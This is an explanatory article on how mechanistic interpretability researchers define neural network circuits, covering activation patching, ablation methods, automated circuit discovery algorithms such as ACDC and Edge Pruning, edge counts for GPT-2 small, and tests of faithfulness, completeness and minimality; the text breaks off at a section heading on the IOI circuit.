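# How Neural Network Circuits Are Defined and Whether They Reappear in Other Models

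## What is inside a neural network, and how do researchers find the parts that matter?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Modern networks are too large to analyse whole, so researchers usually pick one behaviour and search for its circuit, the small group of internal parts and connections that produces it.

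Three questions about circuits remain open. What does a group of parts have to do to count as a circuit? Must the definition state the wiring, meaning which parts feed which others and how strongly, or is it enough to describe the properties of the parts? And does a circuit found in a network of one size reappear in smaller and larger networks? Universality is the hypothesis that similar circuits form in different networks. It matters because many of the detailed studies used toy or small models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if those circuits do not recur elsewhere, each new model will need a large investigation of its own.

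### From neurons to transformers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function, for example one that turns every negative total into zero. The outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. Training gradually adjusts the weights, over many examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody chooses what each neuron will do, so researchers have to discover its role afterwards, if it has one. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the numbers that neurons and layers produce while the network runs, change with the input.

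Most of the circuits discussed below belong to transformers, the design behind large language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Models split text differently, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer then revises. Every layer contains a set of attention heads and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model studied throughout this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

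Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. For the token at position $i$, a head computes an attention weight $a_{ij}$ for that position and for every earlier position $j$; later positions are out of its reach. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head's output is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

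where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned weights belonging to that head. The attention weights add up to one and determine where the head looks. The matrix determines what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, since one pair of weight matrices produces the attention weights and a different pair multiplies out to $W_{OV}$. Two heads could both look at the previous token, for instance, while one copies which word it was and the other copies only whether it was a name.

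An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the vector at that position and contributes its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

### The residual stream

Heads and MLP blocks add to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added.

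Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 can directly read what a component in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of such a link as a "virtual weight", the product of the matrix through which the early component writes to the stream and the matrix through which the late one reads from it. This product may well be close to zero, because the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often uses only 64 or 128 of them. Two heads that use separate dimensions have no direct effect on each other.

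One can therefore draw a transformer as a graph in which every component is a node and an arrow runs from each component to the later ones that can take its output as input. Information only moves forward through the layers, so the arrows never form a loop, and the result is called a directed acyclic graph. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) sets out which arrows to draw for GPT-2 small. Each head receives arrows from everything in earlier layers, each MLP block receives them from earlier layers and from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives them from every component. Including one node for the initial token vectors, the graph has 158 nodes and 11,611 arrows. The arrows that skip layers describe the computation, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the software does not compute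 them one by one. A circuit is a small part of this graph, and researchers have to find out which part.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Setting aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Ferrando and colleagues write each logit with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token vector. Researchers can therefore read off how much a head adds directly to the logit of a given token. This method doesn't show whether a head works indirectly, by changing which tokens a later head attends to. To find those heads, researchers have to intervene in the network while it runs.

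### Patching one head

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The two names may come in either order in the first clause. The simple rule of choosing the name that appears only once solves the task.

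Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure to the plain probability of "Mary". The subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally. Probabilities also distort the size of an effect, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

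Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they made the "corrupted" sentence by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which swaps the two names' roles and makes "John" the right answer.

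| Run | Sentence ends | Activation replaced | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "John gave a drink to" | none | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| Corrupted | "Mary gave a drink to" | none | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Patched | "Mary gave a drink to" | one head's output, from the clean run | 13 | 14.5 | −1.5 |

In the patched run the model processes the corrupted sentence, but the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with what the same head produced in the clean run. The later layers then recompute as usual. Here the logit difference rises from −3 to −1.5. To compare heads, researchers divide that change by the whole distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

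$$\frac{-1.5-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.25$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it completely restored the clean answer. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows where the model carries the information about which name occurs twice.

The map covers only that information. Both sentences are in English and both need a name at the end, so a head that handles either of those facts scores zero even if the model would fail without it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise trying several corrupted prompts that each change something different.

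The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the name with adding random noise to its token vector, and the two methods identified different sets of heads. With noise, one head in the first layer appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, and they recommend swapping the name instead. But when they measured effects by logit difference, swapping detected only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the right name to the output.

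### Necessity and sufficiency

The patched run in the table puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers call this denoising. They can also do noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. This tests something different, namely whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show why researchers need to test components both by restoring them and by corrupting them. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B supply the right inputs. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, yet corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone works, but corrupting A alone has no effect, because B still supplies the right input. A researcher who runs only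 one kind of test will therefore overlook A in one of these two networks. Real transformers contain rough versions of the either-or arrangement. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally supply the name in IOI, other heads partly replaced them.

Researchers usually test whether a component is necessary by ablation, which removes the component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. Noising is resample ablation with a carefully chosen prompt. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on a head's average output as a sort of constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, averaging over sentences containing three unrelated names,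 which removes the information about repetition but keeps other information, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name.

The choice of replacement value can change a component's measured importance by a large factor. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. The first comes from deleting information that the model needed. The second, which they call spoofing, comes from the replacement value itself. It may insert misleading information, as if the model had read a different sentence, or clash with the network's other activations in a way that never occurred in training. To estimate spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage and compared that damage with the damage from standard methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the minimum was 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation,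 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. They argue that the rest is spoofing, so an importance score from zero ablation mostly measures the damage caused by inserting zeros.

Some findings from zero ablation still hold when tested with another method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation on five models and six tasks, then repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. But other kinds of intervention share the underlying problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports measurements showing that three other popular interventions also moved activations away from those the model normally produces.

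Researchers apply the same two tests to whole circuits. Ablating a necessary circuit should damage the behaviour, while ablating everything outside a sufficient circuit should leave the behaviour intact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts the evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

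Patching components one at a time also gives limited information about how they are wired together. Suppose that patching head B moves the logit difference by 0.5. That effect might change if an earlier head A, which feeds B, behaved differently. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching A and B separately generally cannot settle whether it would. Patching A makes B recompute, while patching B leaves A at its clean value, so the experiment never sets the two independently. An explanation can therefore fit every single-head measurement and still be wrong about what happens when both heads change. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, the interaction predicted from the connection between two sites was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching as under separate patching.

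The remedy is to change A and then measure twice, once with B's output replaced and once with B held at its clean output. Kadu and colleagues did this for one connection in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, and repeating the test on 24 new prompts gave a similar result. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

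## What are the nodes and connections of a circuit?

Researchers broadly agree that a circuit is a subgraph of a network, but they define the graph's nodes and edges differently. The nodes can be neurons, attention heads, learned features or pieces of weight matrices. The edges can be numbers stored in the network or quantities computed for a single prompt. The circuits that two papers report for the same behaviour can therefore be rather different kinds of object.

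### Neurons joined by weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave a definition that later work still cites. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In their glossary, the nodes of a circuit are neurons or directions, where a direction is a linear combination of the neurons in one layer. Two nodes have an edge between them if they lie in adjacent layers, and every edge carries a weight. Between two neurons, that is just the weight the network learned. Between a direction $n_1$ in the earlier layer and a direction $n_2$ in the later one, it is

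$$n_1 W n_2^{T}$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights between the layers and each $n$ is a row of numbers giving every neuron's share in the direction.

The choice of nodes affects which connections look important. Suppose two earlier neurons have weights of 0.8 and −0.5 to a later neuron. A direction made of 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second has a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.08 to the same neuron. The direction has almost no connection to the later neuron, even though both of the neurons that make it up have strong ones.

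Olah and colleagues' main example is a family of curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every place in the image, so the link between two neurons is a 5 × 5 grid with one weight for each relative position. In the grid that links a simple, early curve detector to a more sophisticated one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore responds most when the early detector fires at many points along one longer curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron through negative weights. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's orientation.

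Olah and colleagues also set the weights by hand based on this interpretation, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This test makes sense only because their circuits include the strength and sign of each connection. Signs also matter in a four-layer circuit for dogs' heads, where one pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and the two inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. Their definition doesn't specify a task or require the subgraph to reproduce the network's output.

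Even these weights are somewhat simplified. Many of the neurons receive their input through two successive convolutions, which the researchers multiplied together, ignoring one non-linear step in between. They also left out many smaller connections.

A bigger problem is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five things feeds another that responds to five things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them one at a time.

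### Paths through a transformer

The rule about adjacent layers does not fit transformers, because the residual stream links distant layers directly. Elhage and colleagues use virtual weights to extend the idea of a weight to any two layers. Attention adds another difficulty, because the attention weights affect how much of one token's information reaches another position, and these weights change with the text.

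Elhage and colleagues deal with this by describing each head with two matrices. Writing vectors as columns, and leaving out a scaling factor, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

The matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at the attending position into a "query", and $W_K$ turns the vector at the other position into a "key". A larger dot product between the query and key means more attention. The head's $W_{OV}$ matrix, described in the previous section, combines a "value" matrix, which reads from the stream, with an output matrix, which writes back to it.

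They then multiply out the whole model. For a transformer with a single layer of attention and no MLP blocks, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ marks which token stands at position $j$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The first path runs straight through, and every other path passes through one head. If the researcher records the attention weights $a^h_{ij}$ and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens and the paths simply add up.

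In this framework, "circuit" often refers to a single product of matrices. The "OV circuit" of a head is $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of each possible next token. The "QK circuit" is $W_E^{T} W_{QK} W_E$, a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries.

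The tables can explain odd mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV table makes "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". Neither table links "in" to "mind", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

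With two layers of attention, heads can build on each other. A later head can use an earlier head's output to form its queries, its keys or its values, and Elhage and colleagues name these Q-, K- and V-composition. They measure K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ by

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

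where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

Induction heads depend on K-composition. For example, the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" should continue with "ley". At the position of the first "ley", a head in the first layer records that the previous token was "Durs". A second-layer head uses this record as its key. When the model reaches the second "Durs", the second-layer head's query matches that key, so the head attends to the first "ley" and copies it. If the connection ran into the second head's values instead (V-composition), it would affect what information the head moves but not where it attends. An edge in this framework therefore has to specify whether it enters the query, key or value input.

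*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies the scheme to GPT-2 small. It tests every pair of heads in different layers for all three kinds of composition, which makes 28,512 candidate edges, and selects 1,051 of them at a false discovery rate of 5%. A previous-token head in layer 4 ranks first for K-composition into each of the model's five induction heads, as the theory predicts. The median distance between linked heads is five layers, so a graph limited to adjacent layers would miss much of this communication.

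### Heads and MLP blocks joined by messages

Most work on language models now uses the coarser graph described earlier, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes. Conmy and colleagues set out this graph in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced the ACDC algorithm, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls it the standard representation in later circuit research. The circuit is then a subset of the graph's edges. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) state this definition formally in *Seeing Through Circuits* and apply it to image transformers. Each edge gets a 1 if it belongs to the circuit and a 0 if not.

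To cut an edge, researchers change what one node receives from another. If $z_{uv}$ is the 1 or 0 for the edge from $u$ to $v$, the input to $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{u} \left( z_{uv}\, r_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, \tilde{r}_u \right)$$

where $r_u$ is what $u$ outputs in the current run and $\tilde{r}_u$ is what it output on the corrupted prompt. Other nodes can still receive the real $r_u$. This is how cutting an edge differs from ablating a whole head, which changes the head's output for every reader at once. A normal transformer cannot do it, since it keeps only the running total. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, store a list of all earlier outputs and add up a separate total for every node, at a considerable cost in memory.

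ACDC decides which edges to keep by trying to remove each one. It begins with the full graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take the next node and one of the edges that enter it.
2. Cut that edge and run the model on the task's prompts.
3. If the output hardly changes, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, and when the node has none left, to the next node.

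The rule for "hardly changes" is

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current subgraph and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the subgraph without the edge. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$.

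ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small for the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But which edges ACDC keeps depends heavily on the threshold, $\tau$. For indirect object identification (IOI), a run with $\tau$ = 0.0575 selected nine heads, all in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. A run with $\tau$ = 0.00398, on a more detailed version of the graph, kept 443 edges, several of which involved heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

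The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but not the total. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on a copying task in the open model Pythia-160m. With a threshold of 0.00063, the circuit they used to choose that setting diverged from the full model by 0.28, more than 400 times the threshold, because the small effects of thousands of removals had added up.

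The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it removes edges and on what replaces their messages. Order can matter because an edge may seem dispensable only while another edge with the same function is still present, and Conmy and colleagues found one task where it changed the result. They also tested ACDC on two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits in advance. ACDC recovered both circuits exactly when it replaced the removed messages with zeros, but did poorly when it used messages from corrupted inputs. For language models, corrupted inputs seem to work better, since zeros gave far worse circuits on a task about completing Python documentation.

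ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge, which becomes very slow in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates the effects of all the edges together. It multiplies the change in each message, $\tilde{r}_u - r_u$, by the gradient of the output measure, which is the rate at which that measure would respond to a tiny change in what $v$ receives. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this reduces the number of runs from one per edge to a small fixed number. The estimate can fail where the gradient is close to zero at the clean prompt but a large change would matter. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and found that circuits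 from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP.

Both variants score each edge separately and usually keep the highest-scoring ones, so the edges they keep may not connect to each other. This may explain why Makou and colleagues found that, in the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy on the copying task, while ACDC circuits of equal size recovered 79–99%.

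Bhaskar and colleagues developed Edge Pruning, which adjusts every $z_{uv}$ together by gradient descent instead of scoring edges one by one. Each $z_{uv}$ can take any value between 0 and 1 while the method pushes most of them towards 0, and the values are rounded at the end. They compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, using 200 examples and removing 96.6% of the edges. Edge Pruning reached a divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes, ACDC reached 0.92 in about five hours, and EAP reached 3.47 in 21 seconds. Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges. It found a circuit of 1,041 edges that came within three percentage points of the model's accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions. That run used 32 high-end graphics processors.

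All these methods return a circuit as a list of edges to keep. The list omits the strengths and signs that let Olah and colleagues read an algorithm from the weights, so a researcher still has to work out what each message contains.

### Features as nodes

A whole head or MLP block is a large unit, and individual neurons often have several meanings, so some researchers build circuits from learned features instead. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction responds to one recognisable property of the text.

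Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features learned by sparse autoencoders as the nodes. They added "error" nodes to hold the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, because the graph would otherwise leave out part of what the model computes. The weight of an edge is a gradient-based estimate of how much the earlier feature affects the output through the later one. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the set of prompts, the measure of the output and the particular dictionary of features.

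Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, went further in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing part of the model. They trained a "transcoder", a network that imitates the outputs of the MLP blocks using sparse features, and put it in the place of those blocks. To study one prompt, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values from the original model's run, and they add error nodes so that the final output matches exactly. With these parts frozen, the influence of a source feature $s$ on the input of a target feature $t$ is linear:

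$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over the linear paths from source to target. The resulting "attribution graph" has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely outputs. Its edges show how much one node contributed to another.

The method's clarity comes with limitations. Because attention is fixed in advance, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did, which is the interesting part of the induction example. The graph also describes the replacement model, and the real MLP blocks might produce the same outputs in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their interpretations by changing features and observing whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

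*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt in the original network, without a replacement model, and then groups similar circuits. It describes them at three levels of detail: nodes, edges, and pairs made of an edge and one of 64 singular vectors, which split the signal on an edge into separate channels. GPT-2 small has 156 nodes, 10,296 possible edges, and 658,944 possible pairs. The finest level provides some of the detail that researchers hope to get from features, without requiring them to train a dictionary.

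### Changing the network or its units

Another response to tangled circuits is to train networks that have simpler ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of the weights to be exactly zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. To find a circuit, they remove as many nodes as they can while the model still performs a simple task. The nodes are individual neurons and single channels of the attention heads and the residual stream, and the edges are the remaining non-zero weights. These edges are fixed weights, like those of Olah and colleagues, but in a language model. However, sparser models were less capable at a given size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Most of their circuits also come from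 models trained specifically to have interpretable circuits, and they report only preliminary results on using the method to explain ordinary models.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains an existing model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the median circuit shrank from 256 edges to 58 at the same accuracy of 95%. With the 20 highest-scoring heads, the retrained model's circuit was right 94% of the time, while the original model's circuit was still at chance and needed 60 heads. The smaller circuit is easier to inspect, but it belongs to the retrained model. The extra training may have created a shorter route rather than exposing the old one, and the circuit's small size alone is not enough to tell which happened.

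Parameter decomposition leaves the network alone and redefines its parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split the weights themselves into components. The components must add up to the original weights, the model should need only a few of them on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

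$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each component reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A second learned function predicts which components matter for a given input. Training tests this prediction by randomly removing the other components and checking whether the output stays the same.

These papers used toy models, so it was unclear how well the approach would work on large ones. Olah and colleagues treat weights as the edges between nodes, whereas parameter decomposition treats pieces of the weights as the units to look for. To turn a list of active pieces into a graph, a researcher still has to specify how pieces in different layers affect one another.

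### Three meanings of "edge"

So far, "edge" has meant a fixed weight, a message that can be cut, and an attribution on one input. To see how these differ, suppose node $u$ sends a number to node $v$, which multiplies it by a weight of 2. Node $u$ outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt.

| Meaning of "edge" | Value in the example | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 2, whatever the prompt | Olah and colleagues; weight-sparse transformers |
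| Message that can be cut | $v$ receives 6, or 2 after the cut | ACDC, Edge Pruning |
| Attribution on one input | 3 × 2 = 6 on the clean prompt | Attribution graphs |

The weight, the attribution and ACDC's test can lead to different conclusions about whether the connection matters. If $u$ outputs 3 on both prompts, cutting the edge replaces 6 with 6, so ACDC removes the edge, although the weight is still 2 and the attribution is still 6. If $u$ outputs 0 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, the attribution on the clean prompt is zero. But cutting the edge changes what $v$ receives from 0 to 6, so ACDC may well keep it, in which case the model relies on $u$ outputting 0 on the clean prompt.

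EAP falls between two of these meanings. Its scores resemble attributions because they come from gradients, but they estimate the effect of cutting the message.

### How many edges does GPT-2 small have?

Researchers who define nodes as heads and MLP blocks, and edges as the messages between them, still disagree on the size of the graph. Published edge counts for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, range from about 2,000 to more than half a million.

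The basic count is easy to derive. Before any attention layer, the available sources are the token vectors and, for each earlier layer, 12 heads and one MLP block. That makes 1 source for layer 1, 14 for layer 2, 27 for layer 3, and so on up to 144 for layer 12. Over all 12 layers the total is

$$12 + 13 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 11) = 12 + 13 \times 66 = 870$$

An MLP block in GPT-2 small can read from the same sources as the attention heads in its layer, plus those 12 heads themselves. Across the 12 layers, this gives 870 + 144 = 1,014 edges into MLP blocks. The output reads from all 144 heads, all 12 MLP blocks and the embedding, which adds 157 edges.

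The number of edges also depends on how many separate receivers the graph has in each attention layer. If each head has separate query, key and value inputs, a layer has 36 receivers and the 870 becomes 31,320. Merging each head's three inputs leaves 12 receivers per layer and gives the total of 11,611 edges mentioned earlier. Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in a layer one shared input to speed up the search.

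| Graph | Edges into attention | Into MLP blocks | Into output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 870 × 36 = 31,320 | 1,014 | 157 | 32,491 |
| One input per head | 870 × 12 = 10,440 | 1,014 | 157 | 11,611 |
| One input per head, Pythia-160m | 870 × 12 = 10,440 | 870 | 157 | 11,467 |
| One input per attention layer | 870 | 1,014 | 157 | 2,041 |

Li and Janson reach 32,491 by a different grouping. The total of 2,041 matches the figure for GPT-2 small in *Circuit Condensation*. Pythia-160m also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but it runs the attention heads and the MLP block of each layer in parallel. The MLP block therefore gets no input from heads in its own layer, which removes 144 edges and leaves the 11,467 that Makou and colleagues list. This is the only row where the architecture causes the difference, since the other rows show the same network drawn as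 a graph in different ways.

Conmy and colleagues report another total, 32,923, which is 432 more than 32,491. Adding a link from each of the 432 query, key and value inputs to its own head's output would account for the difference. Li and Janson call such links placeholders, because removing one amounts to ablating the whole head.

The choice of nodes and edges determines what a circuit can express. Cutting one edge into an attention layer in the 2,041-edge graph is equivalent to cutting 36 edges in the 32,491-edge graph. A 58-edge circuit in the small graph may therefore contain far more connections than a 100-edge circuit in the large one. Merging inputs also hides distinctions that Elhage and colleagues considered essential. In a graph with one input per head, an edge from the previous-token head to the induction head is the same whether it feeds the keys or the values.

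The graphs above treat a head as one node for the whole text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every head and MLP block a separate node at each token position and adds edges for information that moves between positions. On one set of IOI sentences, this gives GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on average and Llama-3-8B about 25.7 million. The number also grows with the length of the prompt. Merging positions can hide differences in what a head does. In the Python documentation task, the researchers who first worked out the circuit by hand had found one head doing two different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues point out that ACDC's graph could not reveal this because they had merged the positions to save time.

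Researchers often report a circuit's size as a share of all the edges in the model, but these shares are hard to compare between models because the total number of edges varies. Pythia-410m has 24 layers of 16 heads and therefore 80,581 edges, while the larger Pythia-1b has only 16 layers of 8 heads and 10,009 edges. With the thresholds Makou and colleagues chose for the copying task, the circuit had 4.3% of the edges in Pythia-410m and 9.4% in Pythia-1b. The circuit in Pythia-1b therefore had a larger share of the edges but fewer of them, roughly 940 compared with 3,500 in Pythia-410m.

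## What must a subgraph do to count as a circuit?

Any set of edges, even a random one, is a subgraph, so a definition of a circuit has to include a test that most subgraphs fail. Wang and colleagues called a circuit a subgraph "responsible for some behavior" and proposed three tests for this: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers have mostly kept these names but measure the properties differently.

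### Three tests

To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. The circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \approx 0$$

It is complete if the circuit and the model also respond alike to the same damage. For every set $K$ of nodes from the circuit,

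$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

where $\setminus K$ means "without the nodes in $K$". If $K$ is empty, this is the faithfulness test again, so a complete circuit is always faithful.

Finally, the circuit is minimal if every node matters in at least one situation. For each node $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

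is large.

An example adapted from Wang and colleagues shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose a network produces a logit difference of 3 if either of two paths, P1 or P2, is present, and 0 if both are missing. A third part, D, is irrelevant to the task.

| Subgraph | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | No: 0 instead of 3 | No | No |
| P1 | Yes | No: without P1 the circuit gets 0, but the network still gets 3 through P2 | Yes |
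| P1 and P2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P1, P2 and D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never changes anything |

P1 alone reproduces the output exactly, so the faithfulness test misses the backup path. The example also shows why the minimality test needs the set $K$. Removing P1 from the pair has no effect while P2 is present, but lowers the output by 3 once P2 has been removed. Stricter versions of minimality would exclude the backup path. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. One of them, "cardinal" minimality, allows only the smallest possible circuit, so P1 alone would be preferred to the pair.

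A full test of completeness must try every $K$, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Many researchers therefore just remove the whole circuit and check that the network can no longer do the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this simpler test can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a network needs both A and B. A subgraph containing only A passes the test, since removing A stops the behaviour, but A alone can't do the task. By their analysis, the smallest faithful subgraph needs every edge where inputs work jointly, but only one where either input is enough. The smallest complete subgraph needs only one edge in the first case and every edge in the second. For this reason, searches such as ACDC, which rely on noising, tend to drop backup paths, so Chen and colleagues combine noising with denoising.

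### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

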